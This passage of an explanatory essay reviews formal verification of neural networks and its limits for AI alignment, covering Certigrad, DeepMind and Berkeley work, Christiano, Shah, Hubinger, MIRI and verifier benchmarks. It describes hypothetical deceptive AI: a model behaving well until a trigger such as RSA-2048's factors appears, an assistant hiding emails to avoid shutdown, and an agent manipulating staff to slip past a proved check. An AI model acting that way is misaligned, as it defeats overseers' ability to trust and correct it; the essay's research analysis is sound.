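If the true slope is 3, the program's estimates must average 3, so it may estimate 1 half of the time and 5 the other half, but not 1 and 4. During the proof, the team found two mistakes in a short piece of code that stores intermediate results, and several conditions missing from their specification. Certigrad then matched TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, at training a model of handwritten digits, and took only 7 per cent longer for each pass through the data.

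The theorem assumes numbers with unlimited precision, and the team did not verify the library that multiplies the matrices. The team proved that the model they trained meets the theorem's conditions, but each new model has to meet them too. Even without these gaps, the theorem would not cover what a model learns. A braking system trained on records of people who braked too late would learn to brake too late, even if all its gradients were correct.

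### What DeepMind and Berkeley promised

In their 2019 post, Kohli and colleagues called for algorithms that could prove a network consistent with a specification "for all possible inputs". Their own proofs covered all inputs in small regions around test examples. They also warned that no amount of testing can guarantee that a system will "behave as we want". A proof cannot guarantee this either, unless the specification captures everything that people want. The team acknowledged later in the post that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely.

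Chongli Qin, who worked on the team's proofs about energy and sums, said in a talk after GPT-3 appeared that the team wanted every algorithm DeepMind deployed to go through "certain specification checks". This is a promise to check systems, and a system can pass a check without being proved safe. She also said that nobody had yet found an image classifier that was completely robust to small perturbations, and that developers should expect their metrics to be flawed.

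The Berkeley group's aim was narrower. Seshia and colleagues wanted assurances about a machine in a given environment, and doubted that engineers could prove even those at design time for driving. In 2021, Seshia still motivated the work with networks that are easy to fool and accidents involving self-driving cars. The group could have achieved everything it set out to do without learning how to control the goals of a much more capable system. (Stuart Russell, also at Berkeley, proposed "provably beneficial" AI, which is a different idea: the machine starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour.)

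### A wish list and a list of gaps

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 for experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. It considers technologies that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. In an appendix of research questions, Brundage and colleagues suggest three properties that people might want to prove about an AI system:

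- Its internal processes attain the goals specified for it.
- Its goals stay constant when adversaries try to change them.
- Adversarial inputs can deceive it only to a limited extent.

Katz and colleagues had already begun to prove limits on deception for small regions of input. The other two properties come closer to a claim about an advanced AI's goals, but they are weaker than they may sound. Brundage and colleagues note that the goals people want are often difficult to specify, and a goal that never changes may have been wrong from the beginning. Brundage and colleagues ask for constant goals as a defense against attackers, since their report covers deliberate misuse and leaves unintended harm to other work. An operating system with a proof like seL4's could help stop an intruder from altering a network's weights, but it could not stop someone from manipulating the network through its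 inputs.

Brundage and colleagues record "substantial skepticism" at the workshop about verifying AI systems, because some of these systems are so complex. They thought that more analysis was needed, and that engineers might still verify the hardware or some aspects of an image classifier when they could not verify the whole system.

Two years later, the prospects had not improved much. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, describe formal verification of machine learning as "still in their infancy", referring to its techniques. The report is about "verifiable claims", but it uses the term loosely for any claim that evidence can support or refute. None of its ten recommendations concerns formal verification, which it discusses in an appendix. The appendix gives three reasons why progress was difficult:

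- A model may behave differently in use than it did in tests, which makes it hard to state formal claims about its behaviour.
- Some learning systems are hard to describe in the mathematics that existing verifiers use.
- Real models are usually too large for those verifiers.

Brundage and colleagues concluded that verifying AI still required specifications designed for it, new methods for proving that systems meet them, and closer collaboration between AI and formal methods researchers to produce networks that are easier to verify. DeepMind had started to train such networks using interval bound propagation. The report also cites researchers who found that proofs of robustness around individual inputs were not mature enough to justify claims about a system's dependability or security.

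It is more positive about the conventional software around a network, and cites Certigrad as an example. Another team had used an established analysis tool on YOLO, a popular open-source object-recognition program, and found many places where the program did not check the data it received, so it could load incorrect but plausible weights. A proof about the intended weights would then be valid but would not apply to the network in use. Proofs about the training code, the network and the surrounding software therefore complement one another but cannot replace one another.

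### Where verification fits in DeepMind's framework

In 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, the programme of a 2019 workshop at a leading machine learning conference, explains the three categories:

| Category | What it means | Some of the problems it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Defining the purpose of the system | Systems that exploit a badly chosen reward; harmful side effects; fairness |
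| Robustness | Designing the system to withstand perturbations | Verification; worst-case performance; safe exploration during training |
| Assurance | Monitoring, understanding and controlling the system before and during use | Interpretability; monitoring; systems that learn to avoid being interrupted |

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later adopted these categories. The workshop's organisers placed verification under robustness. Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner, which keeps cleaning up the same dirt, has a specification failure, which no proof of robustness would fix. An AI would need all three to keep to its intended goals. People would have to choose the right purpose, the system would have to pursue it in unfamiliar situations, and somebody would have to be able to notice if it did not and stop it.

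### Kohli's case for a shared problem

In his 2019 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Kohli argued that near-term and long-term safety have similar fundamental problems. Researchers speak of "value alignment" in one context and "specification consistency" in the other, but in both they want a system to do what people asked of it. He described machine learning as a "translation service" that takes a specification and returns a system that is supposed to satisfy it. On this view, a more capable system needs a richer specification, but the basic task of checking the translation stays the same.

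Wiblin said that two years earlier many people had considered the two kinds of problem quite different, and Kohli thought researchers were gradually realising how much they shared. Kohli allowed one important exception, which was that no known language could specify the tasks of a system that can do anything. This considerably weakens his argument as it applies to proof, because verification cannot start without a specification. Qin was more cautious. She considered the long term equally important but said "my imagination fails me" when she tried to think about it, and she preferred near-term problems because she could write down the formulas.

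Kohli also argued that safety work makes progress possible rather than slowing it. He compared it to wearing a seat belt, which makes more difference on a longer journey. If each kilometre carries a 1 in 40,000 risk of a trip-ending accident without a belt, and half that risk with one, the difference over one kilometre is negligible. Over 40,000 kilometres, about the distance around the world, a driver has a 37 per cent chance of finishing without a belt and a 61 per cent chance with one.

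The methods reduced performance by very different amounts. Certigrad's proof added nothing to its running time, and the whole system was only 7 per cent slower than TensorFlow. The Berkeley drone flew its course more slowly with a verified backup, but without one it sometimes crashed. DeepMind's verified training reduced performance much more. It made networks far less accurate on unaltered colour photographs, so a developer who only needed accuracy on such photographs would have been worse off using it.

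The comparison also assumes that the driver is the one harmed in an accident. If most of the harm falls on other people, a company may achieve its own goals without taking safety precautions. Wiblin asked whether it would be better to delay some work on capabilities until safety research had caught up. Kohli replied that it depended on the context. He said developers ought to understand a system before using it where lives are at stake, but could experiment more freely on a proof of concept. He also agreed that work on capabilities generally makes systems safer. This follows if the main danger is that the specification is translated poorly, but if the specification itself is wrong, translating it better may only produce a system that pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

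### From a proved property to intended goals

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its bills, and a verifier proves that the agent never pays an invoice without a matching order in the database. The company wants to pay only for things it needs. But the agent can also send emails, and if it persuades employees to enter orders for things nobody needs, it can pay the invoices without violating the proved property. To rule this out, the company would need a formal definition of improper persuasion and a model of how its employees respond to emails.

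If a proof covered every effect that an AI could have, and the specification allowed only acceptable effects, the AI's goals would not matter, because it could do no harm whatever it wanted. When a proof covers only some of its behaviour, the rest still depends on its goals. Getting from proofs about networks and machines to a guarantee about an advanced AI therefore requires at least five further premises:

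1. Somebody can state what people intend as a formal requirement for every task the AI might take on.
2. The environment model includes everything the AI can affect, including people.
3. Proofs about the parts combine into a proof about the whole.
4. The proof stays valid when the system learns or changes itself.
5. A verifier can handle a system of that size.

None of the programmes supplied all of these, and none supplied any of them for a general-purpose AI. Kohli's team hoped that systems could learn specifications from human feedback, and wrote that increasingly intelligent agents would require this. A verifier could then check the agent against the learned specification, but it could not show that the specification matched what people meant.

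The Berkeley group proposed handling an incomplete environment model by monitoring the model's assumptions and switching to a safe backup when one failed. The company could similarly stop all payments. But a monitor cannot easily check the relevant assumption, which is that employees enter orders on their own judgement.

Seshia and colleagues pointed to existing theories for combining proofs about digital circuits and embedded systems, but wrote that "we do not as yet have such theories" for AI-based systems. They wanted verification of systems that keep learning either to account for future changes or to continue while the system was running, but did not show how to do this for a large network. Russell and colleagues had also left the harder case of self-modifying systems open. The largest networks that DeepMind had trained for verification by 2018 were image classifiers, and the proofs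 for them covered very small changes to each picture.

More limited proofs can still reduce the harm that an AI with the wrong goals could do. If conventional software caps the agent's payments at $1,000 a day, engineers can verify that software without understanding the agent or defining good purchasing. The agent may still waste $1,000 a day, or cause harm that involves no payments, but the company has a firm limit on one kind of loss. The Berkeley group took a similar approach with its verified backup for drones.

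*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) later made some of the missing premises explicit. It calls for a world model that describes how an AI affects the outside world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. These correspond to *E*, Φ and the verifier in the Berkeley paper, but the world model has to cover the effects of AI systems with a high degree of autonomy and general intelligence. For the bill-paying agent, the model would have to include the employees who read the agent's emails.

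## What did alignment researchers think of them?

Alignment researchers mostly liked the verification work but doubted that it would solve their own problem. Many could imagine engineers one day proving properties of very large networks. They had more trouble imagining which properties to prove, since nobody could write down the behaviour they wanted from an advanced AI.

### Christiano on the worst case

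Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, assessed verification in a February 2018 essay. He worked on "prosaic" alignment, aligning very capable AI built with methods much like today's. He thought this might be impossible, and that the difficulty of guaranteeing worst-case behaviour was one of the most likely reasons. A single failure by a powerful system could do irreversible damage, so good average performance is not enough.

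Christiano wanted to rule out only malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively bad. This narrower aim made him more hopeful. An assistant that hides emails from its owner so that nobody switches it off has failed malignly, while one that books the wrong flight has made what Christiano would call a benign mistake. He admitted that the line can blur. If a system predicts people's preferences slightly wrongly and then searches every strategy for the one with the best predicted score, the small error can lead it to choose a strategy that works against what people actually want.

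One way to find malign failures is to train a second system to look for inputs that cause them, and then train the first system on those inputs. Christiano worried that this search gets harder as it goes on. If the *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, the first 20 take 24 days in total and the next five take about two years. The world is far more complicated than any training procedure, so it will eventually produce failures that the search never reached.

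A proof would cover those too. Christiano cited Reluplex and the certified defences of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang as examples, and saw two obstacles to going further. One was the complexity of large networks. He thought verifying them was "not clearly doomed" if developers could train a network to be easy to verify and only wanted to prove an easy property that it satisfied by a wide margin. (Gowal and colleagues published their results on training for verifiability later that year.) The other obstacle was the specification, which at first looked to him like an "unfixable deal-breaker", though he then suggested three ways around it.

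### Doing without a written specification

The simplest substitute for a specification is a trusted overseer's judgement. Verification tools can't analyse a person, but they might be able to analyse a learned model of that person's judgements. The model can be very slow, because nobody needs it once the proof is finished. Even if it takes an hour to judge an answer that a fast network produces in a second, developers could verify that the fast network never gives an answer the slow model would classify as catastrophic, and then deploy only the fast network. Somebody would still have to make the slow model reliable.

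Christiano's next suggestion was to build up that reliability in stages, using amplification, his name for getting a stronger overseer out of a weaker one:

1. Start with a process, *H*, that is simple enough for people to trust a model of it.
2. Let *H* tackle harder questions by splitting them up and passing the parts to many copies of itself. People can trust a model of the whole group if they trust the model of each member.
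3. Train a fast network to answer as the group would, and verify it against the model of the group.
4. Use the verified network as the new *H*, and repeat.

Everything then depends on the starting point. Christiano thought developers might restrict the starting point to a small range of questions, use weaker models there, or replace the human with some simple, explicit core of reasoning.

His last suggestion needs no specification in the usual sense. It starts from the fact that a verifier and an attacker work on the same problem. An attacker looks for one bad input, and a verifier tries to prove that none exists. The most direct proof would list every input with its harmless result, but that list would be impossibly long. A verifier shortens the proof by assuming an attacker with more freedom than the real world allows. In the two-node ReLU network whose output, *y*, never exceeds 1 on a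 real input, interval bounds let this imaginary attacker set each node's output to anything from 0 to 1, and so reach *y* = 2. If the requirement is that *y* stays below 2.5, even the imaginary attacker fails, so a single addition proves that the network meets the requirement.

In this example, somebody had to write down the 2.5. Christiano proposed instead using a judge that detects catastrophes, and extending it to assess the attacker's impossible moves as well. Developers would then train an attacker against this judge. If the attacker failed, the result would no longer be a proof in the traditional sense. He expected it to have a "subtle statistical interpretation", but did not work that out.

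Christiano called himself an outsider to all this research. He expected the three ideas to give only partial solutions, which developers would have to combine with other methods.

### Shah's objections

Shah replied that the missing specification did seem to rule out verification unless other methods supplied one. He thought verification could in theory be used only to pass a guarantee from one model to another, but that this would take a lot of resources in practice. Most verifiers are designed on the assumption that the specification can be consulted quickly and as often as needed, but consulting an overseer's judgements is slow. Somebody also has to extend the overseer's judgements on a few inputs to every possible input.

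Christiano answered that the speed of the specification was not the main issue. If the specification takes somewhat more computation to run than the network, verification should take somewhat more too. Shah accepted this and restated his concern in terms of how often the specification must be consulted. He suspected that a worst-case guarantee takes orders of magnitude more consultations than training does, and that the ratio gets worse as the environment gets more complex. Christiano doubted that this was always true. Verification might add little computation if the behaviour is hard to learn and takes up almost all of a network's capacity, while the safety property is easy, meaning that some network close to any given one already has it. Shah agreed that his own concern was not a clear obstruction.

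In DeepMind's experiments with interval bounds, robustness reduced accuracy so little on handwritten digits that it was close to being an easy property in Christiano's sense, but this was not true for colour photographs. The experiments provide little evidence about Shah's worry about the resources needed to consult a specification, because theirs was a label and a number, which a verifier can consult with almost no computation.

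Shah still wanted more research on verification, since it seemed to remove some ways for a system to fail. But he saw no reason to expect a strong argument that the worst case would be acceptable.

### Traffic lights

Shah returned to the subject in 2019, when his Alignment Newsletter covered Kohli's interview. Kohli had compared AI safety to ordinary software engineering, where programmers accept most bugs but use testing and formal verification for critical systems such as traffic lights. Shah liked the comparison, and said that it had shaped much of his own thinking. But he guessed that engineers can write down the safety requirement for traffic lights. For a crossroads it might be

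always not (north–south is green and east–west is green).

Each of the two directions at the traffic light shows red, amber or green, which gives nine combinations, and the requirement forbids one of them. Mistakes in long-term AI safety can do at least as much harm, but nobody can write the corresponding formula. Shah felt this was "a qualitative difference" from the problems programmers had solved before. He expected Kohli to disagree, but was not sure why.

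Shah credited Kohli with treating specification learning as a key area of research. When a reader asked where in the interview Kohli had said so, Shah reread the passage and conceded that it was more about how much a specification language can express than about learning specifications. The DeepMind team's 2019 post was better evidence, since it lists the topic. Specification learning was the part of DeepMind's programme that came closest to answering the alignment researchers' main objection, but Shah knew of no work on it beyond the idea itself.

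The reader also asked what Shah had learned from the analogy with programming. Shah said it was not much use for finding solutions, and that this was why he had never done a project combining programming languages with AI, although he was unusually well qualified to.

### Harm that a system causes on purpose

In the same newsletter, Shah called it extremely unlikely that an AI would take an irreversible, catastrophic action by accident, and said he was much more worried about one that was "adversarially optimizing against us". He was discussing a theorem by Vanessa Kosoy, who studies mathematical guarantees for learning agents, but the remark bears directly on proofs about a perturbation radius, because robustness to small changes protects against accidental mistakes.

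An agent might handle a company's accounts honestly until it sees an unguarded one, and then empty it. Such an agent could be proven robust, but the proof would show only that it reliably handles guarded accounts honestly and steals from unguarded ones.

Christiano had illustrated the same difficulty with aliens who breed humans to do mathematics. If the aliens test only behaviour, they may conclude that these humans faithfully solve any problem they receive. But the humans may be cooperating because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape. The aliens could discover this by looking inside the humans' heads, and Christiano hoped that people could do something similar with networks.

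Kosoy did not accept that accident and intention are so distinct. Suppose an agent chooses its actions by weighing several hypotheses about the world, and one of them is a scheming predictor, which predicts correctly until a false prediction would cause a disaster. The agent that relies on this predictor is merely ignorant, even though the predictor acts deliberately. Kosoy's algorithm would detect that its hypotheses disagreed about an important choice and would ask a human adviser. Shah asked what would happen if the adviser did not understand the choice either, for example because a complicated gadget the AI had built was secretly a self-replicating robot. Kosoy replied that the AI would have to justify its plans in terms the adviser could follow, although she thought this was not enough to prevent manipulation.

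Other researchers thought the alignment field took robustness too lightly. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, criticises the common assumption that vulnerability to attack will disappear as systems become more capable. Programs like AlphaZero play board games better than any person and are still highly vulnerable. This matters for alignment because many proposals use one network to judge another. If the judge gives high scores to some absurd answers, a system trained to score well has an incentive to find them, even without an outside attacker. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had a similar view of training. He expected a trained network to do roughly what its loss function rewards, but with "weird squiggles" around inputs that look typical, and powerful optimisation to seek out unusual inputs.

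The two concerns overlap because a scheme for detecting bad intentions may fail if its judge is not robust, although robustness proofs do not themselves reveal bad intentions. The regions of permitted changes that DeepMind's team could verify were still far too small to show that such a judge would be robust, because an optimiser searching for high scores need not stay within 8/255 of a test image.

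### Relaxed adversarial training

The proposal that developed Christiano's essay furthest was Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), work he did at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance. Hubinger wanted to guarantee that a system behaves acceptably even if training has given it the wrong goal. Even a useless answer or an honest mistake would count as acceptable.

The hardest case is a deceptive system that behaves well in training while it waits for a chance to misbehave. Hubinger takes an example from Christiano involving RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody had found at the time. The system could behave well until its input contained the primes, which it can check with one multiplication. Developers cannot trigger the bad behaviour in a test without factoring the number first, but somebody may publish the factors years later. A proof about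 small regions around test inputs would not help either, since none of those regions contains the factors.

Christiano's remedy was to relax the attacker's job. The attacker no longer has to produce the dangerous input and only has to describe it, for instance as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. An overseer, made by amplifying the system itself, then estimates two probabilities for each description α, and their product is

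P(the input fits α) × P(the system behaves unacceptably, given that it does).

The attacker looks for the kind of input that is most likely to turn up and make the system misbehave. The training penalty is the highest such probability the attacker can find. Suppose the factors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning up, and the overseer thinks the system would then have a 90 per cent chance of misbehaving. Multiplying the two gives 0.0009. If 20 per cent of inputs mention a password and the system misuses one in 1,000 of those, the result is 0.0002. The penalty would be 0.0009, and training would start with the factors.

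The weighting also lets Hubinger allow descriptions that Christiano had to forbid, such as "an input that would make the system want to kill everyone". Christiano forbade them because no system could be safe on inputs defined that way. With the weighting, a description that fits almost no realistic input has a tiny probability, so the penalty is tiny too.

Hubinger's approach resembles Christiano's verification without a specification. In both, developers let the attacker use more than real inputs, and a judge replaces a written requirement. But Reluplex would back up the answer by searching every case, while Hubinger's overseer has to be well calibrated about situations it can't produce, which is much harder to check.

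Hubinger also worked out what developers could conclude if a system could not tell training from use at all. Suppose it behaves acceptably for *m* steps of training, and every probability of misbehaving was equally plausible beforehand. The probability that it misbehaves at least once in the next *n* steps is

*n* / (*m* + *n* + 1).

After a million steps of training, this is about 1 per cent for 10,000 steps of use and 50 per cent for a million. The probability is almost the same, *n*/(*m* + *n*), for a deceptive system that misbehaves at random, at the rate that gives it the best chance of surviving training and then striking. But most systems run for far longer than 10,000 steps, and a system may be able to tell from the date alone that training is over.

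For anything stronger, developers have to see inside the system. Hubinger concluded that the whole approach depends on transparency, and that its most critical condition is the existence of a competitive system that can demonstrate to its overseer that it is acceptable. DeepMind's verified training had met a small version of this condition, but with much lower accuracy on colour photographs. This is a discouraging precedent, but not a strong one, because robustness to pixel changes is very different from acceptable behaviour.

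A commenter also warned that if developers train a system against a test of acceptability, it may learn only to pass the test. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns. He hoped that the test would only have to work before the system became deceptive, and that developers could use it to enforce some easily verified condition that rules out deception, such as the system caring only about its immediate task.

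Researchers kept pursuing the idea after the hope of proving it had faded. Several of the 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI that Hubinger surveyed in 2020 included relaxed adversarial training. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) used the ordinary, unrelaxed kind to try to stop a text generator from continuing a story with somebody getting injured. A classifier filtered the continuations, and people, some using a software tool, looked for injuries that it let through so that the team could train on them. This is the search that Christiano had described, and it has the same limitation, which is that nobody knows what the searchers missed.

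### Dougherty's three cases

In 2021 Quinn Dougherty, who enjoyed working with proof assistants, asked in *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification* whether an expert in such tools could help to prevent an AI catastrophe. He distinguished three possibilities:

- **Formally specifiable safety:** somebody will write down what safe behaviour is, in a form that a computer can check.
- **Informally specifiable safety:** somebody will write it down in mathematics or philosophy, but not in a form that a computer can use.
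- **Nonspecifiable safety:** nobody will ever write it down.

Verification tools help only if safety can be formally specified. Dougherty was not sure that mathematics could be precise and yet impossible in principle for a computer to check. But he argued that if checking it takes ten times as much engineering, developers will not do it, so it will go unchecked either way.

Dougherty had hoped to find a use for verification experts in Stuart Russell's plan for "provably beneficial" AI. Russell sketches a theorem that, with very high probability, a machine's behaviour will be close in value to the best possible. Dougherty objected that Russell does not explain how to check that real software satisfies the theorem, or how high the probability has to be. The threshold matters if a single failure is fatal. With 1,000 independent systems, each 99.9 per cent safe, there is a 63 per cent chance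 that at least one fails.

A specification could also arrive too late. Dougherty imagined a world in which researchers solve the main alignment problems in 2035 with a method called New Optimization, and companies rush out products based on loose versions of it. In 2043 somebody publishes a complete formal specification and demonstrates how to certify software against it, but nobody adopts it. His precedent was Tony Hoare, a pioneer of formal methods, who admitted in 1995 that he had expected programmers to embrace these methods gratefully, and that most failures had turned out to have other causes, such as poor analysis of what the software needed to do.

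Dougherty thought there was a two-thirds to three-quarters chance that this was not a useful career for reducing existential risk. He saw more promise in verifying parts of large systems, for example by showing that a smart city never turns all its traffic lights green at once, and in helping to write standards and regulations.

By then Shah worked at DeepMind. His newsletter summarised the essay and added that no one, not even Russell's research centre at Berkeley, seemed to expect the formally specifiable case to hold in practice. In reply to a researcher who builds testing tools, he wrote that anything that relies on writing safety properties in a formal language seemed "not that helpful", because people "just don't get such clean safety properties". He preferred to test systems against learned, imperfect properties.

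The researcher he was answering had argued, more practically, that writing a safety property as code is useful even without a proof. It forces people to be clear about what they mean, and a computer can then search for violations. It also tends to make teams more productive, and it may teach machine learning developers to value specifications. The Berkeley group had found something similar with TaxiNet, where a one-line requirement about the centreline helped them find several faults but did not lead to a proof.

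Others were more optimistic about proofs themselves. One participant in the discussion thought the open problems of AGI safety were particularly well suited to formal methods, provided that researchers develop the program and the proof together instead of verifying the program afterwards. Most learning algorithms fit in a few lines, and aircraft makers already keep safety-critical code small and separate from the entertainment system. But a proof about a training algorithm, like Certigrad's, doesn't show what the network has learned. The same exchange included an estimate that specifying alignment would be about as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the best-known open question in computer science.

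### Did MIRI want a proof?

Many people assumed that MIRI would accept nothing less than a mathematical proof. Shah's newsletter reported that one researcher gave about a 10 per cent probability to the claim that any design not based on mathematical principles will be unsafe, which he called a caricature of MIRI's position. A reader then asked whether MIRI really believed that an AI without a formal proof of safety would cause human extinction.

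MIRI had rejected the simplest version of this idea in a 2013 article, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. The article begins with an encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979. In the basic scheme, the sender squares the message, divides by a large number, *n*, and transmits the remainder. With *n* = 77, for example, the message 10 becomes 23. Rabin proved that anyone who can decrypt the messages can also factor *n*, a task believed to be very hard.

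Rabin's proof is correct, but his theorem did not cover attackers who can get the owner to decrypt something, and such an attacker can still break the basic scheme. The attacker squares 10, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77, and asks the owner to decrypt 23. The owner may answer 45, because 45² also leaves a remainder of 23. The difference between 45 and 10 is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, so the attacker has factored *n*.

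On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, answer "No" to the question "Are you saying we need provably safe AI?" They add that a proof of safety is probably impossible even in principle, because people may be wrong about how the world works. Their example is the rowhammer attack. A proof about a computer's circuit diagram may show that no program can change a certain memory cell without writing to it. But if a program changes the cells on either side rapidly enough, the electrical disturbance can alter the one in the middle. The proof of seL4 depends on the same kind of assumption about hardware. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, makes the more general point that reality is both complicated and "partially unknown".

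Yudkowsky and Soares think developers are so far from knowing how to give a superhuman AI the right goals that disaster is the default outcome, rather than a small risk that is hard to eliminate. They compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, where the quality of the seat belts doesn't matter.

MIRI's thinking was nevertheless demanding in a way that most verification work was not. Dougherty quotes Yudkowsky's advice that code "should just never hurt you", whatever the value of unknowns such as how fast an AI can improve itself. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* quotes a similar test: if the AI suddenly became omniscient and omnipotent, would running its code lead to bad outcomes? Under this test, an AI that would do harm if it could has a bug, even if it currently can't.

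A verified limit on an agent's payments would not help the agent pass this test, because the limit restricts what the agent can do, while the test concerns what it would do without any limits. Engineers who want to contain a flawed system can reasonably ignore the test, since containment is useful when the system would fail it. MIRI, however, thought that a system that needed containing was the wrong one to build.

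## Did the proof methods reach large language models?

The proof methods reached small language models and parts of somewhat larger ones, but not the models people use today. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Current models are far too large for existing verifiers, they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and nobody has a formula for which outputs are acceptable. A faster computer would help with the size, and better mathematics might help with the operations, but neither would provide that formula.

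### Size

Researchers compare verifiers every year in the VNN-COMP competition. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It calculates linear bounds on the network's output, adjusts their slopes to tighten them, and splits ReLU nodes into cases only where the bounds are still too loose. A graphics processor handles thousands of these cases at once.

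Reluplex ran for about ten days on its ACAS Xu checks and left several unfinished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 checks in the competition's version within the limit of 116 seconds per check, and the winner settled many in about two seconds. Part of the speedup comes from faster hardware.

These are some of the winner's results:

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
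|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier for Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 and 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two sentence classifiers | 4,000 each | 418 | 662 | 0 |

Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer.

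The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most of the network's nodes on the same side of zero. Much smaller networks can be harder. When α,β-CROWN checked six image classifiers produced by verified training, it ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

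Memory sets a more definite limit. A verifier usually has to fit the network's weights and large tables of coefficients for its linear bounds on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 nodes, whose weights alone take up 4 gigabytes. They tried two ways of spreading the work over two processors.

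When Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided both the weights and the coefficients, each processor needed half as much memory but had to use interval bounds for some layers. The resulting bounds barely changed on a network with two layers of 256 nodes, but were off by more than 700 on one with six such layers. When they divided only the weights and reassembled each layer as it was needed, the bounds did not change, but peak memory on wide networks fell by only 34 to 39 per cent. Once the verifier starts splitting into cases, most of the memory goes to the adjustable slopes, which neither method divides. Language model developers already train across thousands of processors, and verifiers could borrow more of their techniques, but these results suggest the savings will be smaller than in training.

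### Why attention is harder to bound

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design built around attention. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer multiplies that token's query by every token's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for each token. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer then averages the values using these weights.

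A ReLU node depends on one uncertain number, and its graph is two straight lines. A score depends on products of two uncertain numbers, and the graph of a product is a curved, saddle-shaped surface. Suppose *q* lies between 1 and 3 and *k* between 2 and 4. Two flat planes lie on or above the surface *qk* everywhere in this range:

4*q* + *k* − 4 and 2*q* + 3*k* − 6.

Each is exact in some places and loose in others:

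| *q* | *k* | True product | First plane | Second plane | Average of the planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

In 2020, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues published a verifier for transformers that always used the first kind of plane. Using whichever plane is lower would give a tighter bound, but the verifier would then have to consider two cases for every product. A layer that processes 100 tokens, each represented by a list of 512 numbers, computes more than 5 million products for the attention scores alone.

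Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way to use both planes without splitting. The lower of two numbers *U* and *V* equals

*U* − ReLU(*U* − *V*),

so they could apply the standard linear relaxation of ReLU. The result is a mixture, (1 − α)*U* + α*V*, which is a valid limit for any α between 0 and 1. An optimiser then looks for the best α for each product.

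They tested this on ten small transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative, changing the numbers that represent one word. With a single layer, the method did about as well as Shi's. With six layers, it could prove robustness for changes up to 3.6 times as large as Shi's could. The advantage grows with depth because imprecision in one layer carries over into the next. Six layers is shallow for a language model, and Liu and colleagues say transformer verification is at "a very early stage".

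Softmax adds a further difficulty, because raising one token's weight lowers the others. Suppose two tokens have values of 10 and 0, and each score lies between 0 and 1. The average is highest when the first score is 1 and the second is 0, which gives

10 × e / (e + 1) = 7.3.

A verifier that bounded the numerator and denominator of this fraction separately would get an upper bound of 13.6, even though no average of 10 and 0 can exceed 10. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) prove that the true maximum always occurs when every score is at one end of its range. For 100 tokens that leaves 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, but sorting the tokens by value reduces them to about a hundred. No method that uses only the range of each score can give a tighter bound, so any further improvement has to use how the scores vary together. They tested the method on attention models for small images.

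The vision transformers at VNN-COMP show how far the proof methods remain from large language models. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow, with two or three layers, and replaced one standard operation with an easier one. They cut each image into only 4 or 16 patches, which serve as tokens, and allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 cases. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but these may be unreliable. The designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a faulty verifier could declare every case proved without losing points. ACT was penalized on ten problems elsewhere in the competition.

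*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a verifier to a real language model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The aim is to prove that the model's most likely next token stays the same when the numbers representing the input change slightly. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, too many to analyse one by one, so the method examines the 20 leading candidates closely and uses a single rough limit for the rest. In one set of 50 samples, 25 passed the close examination and failed only because the rough limit was too loose. A tighter limit might extend the method to larger changes. The proof covers only one token, but an answer can run to thousands, and each token affects those that follow.

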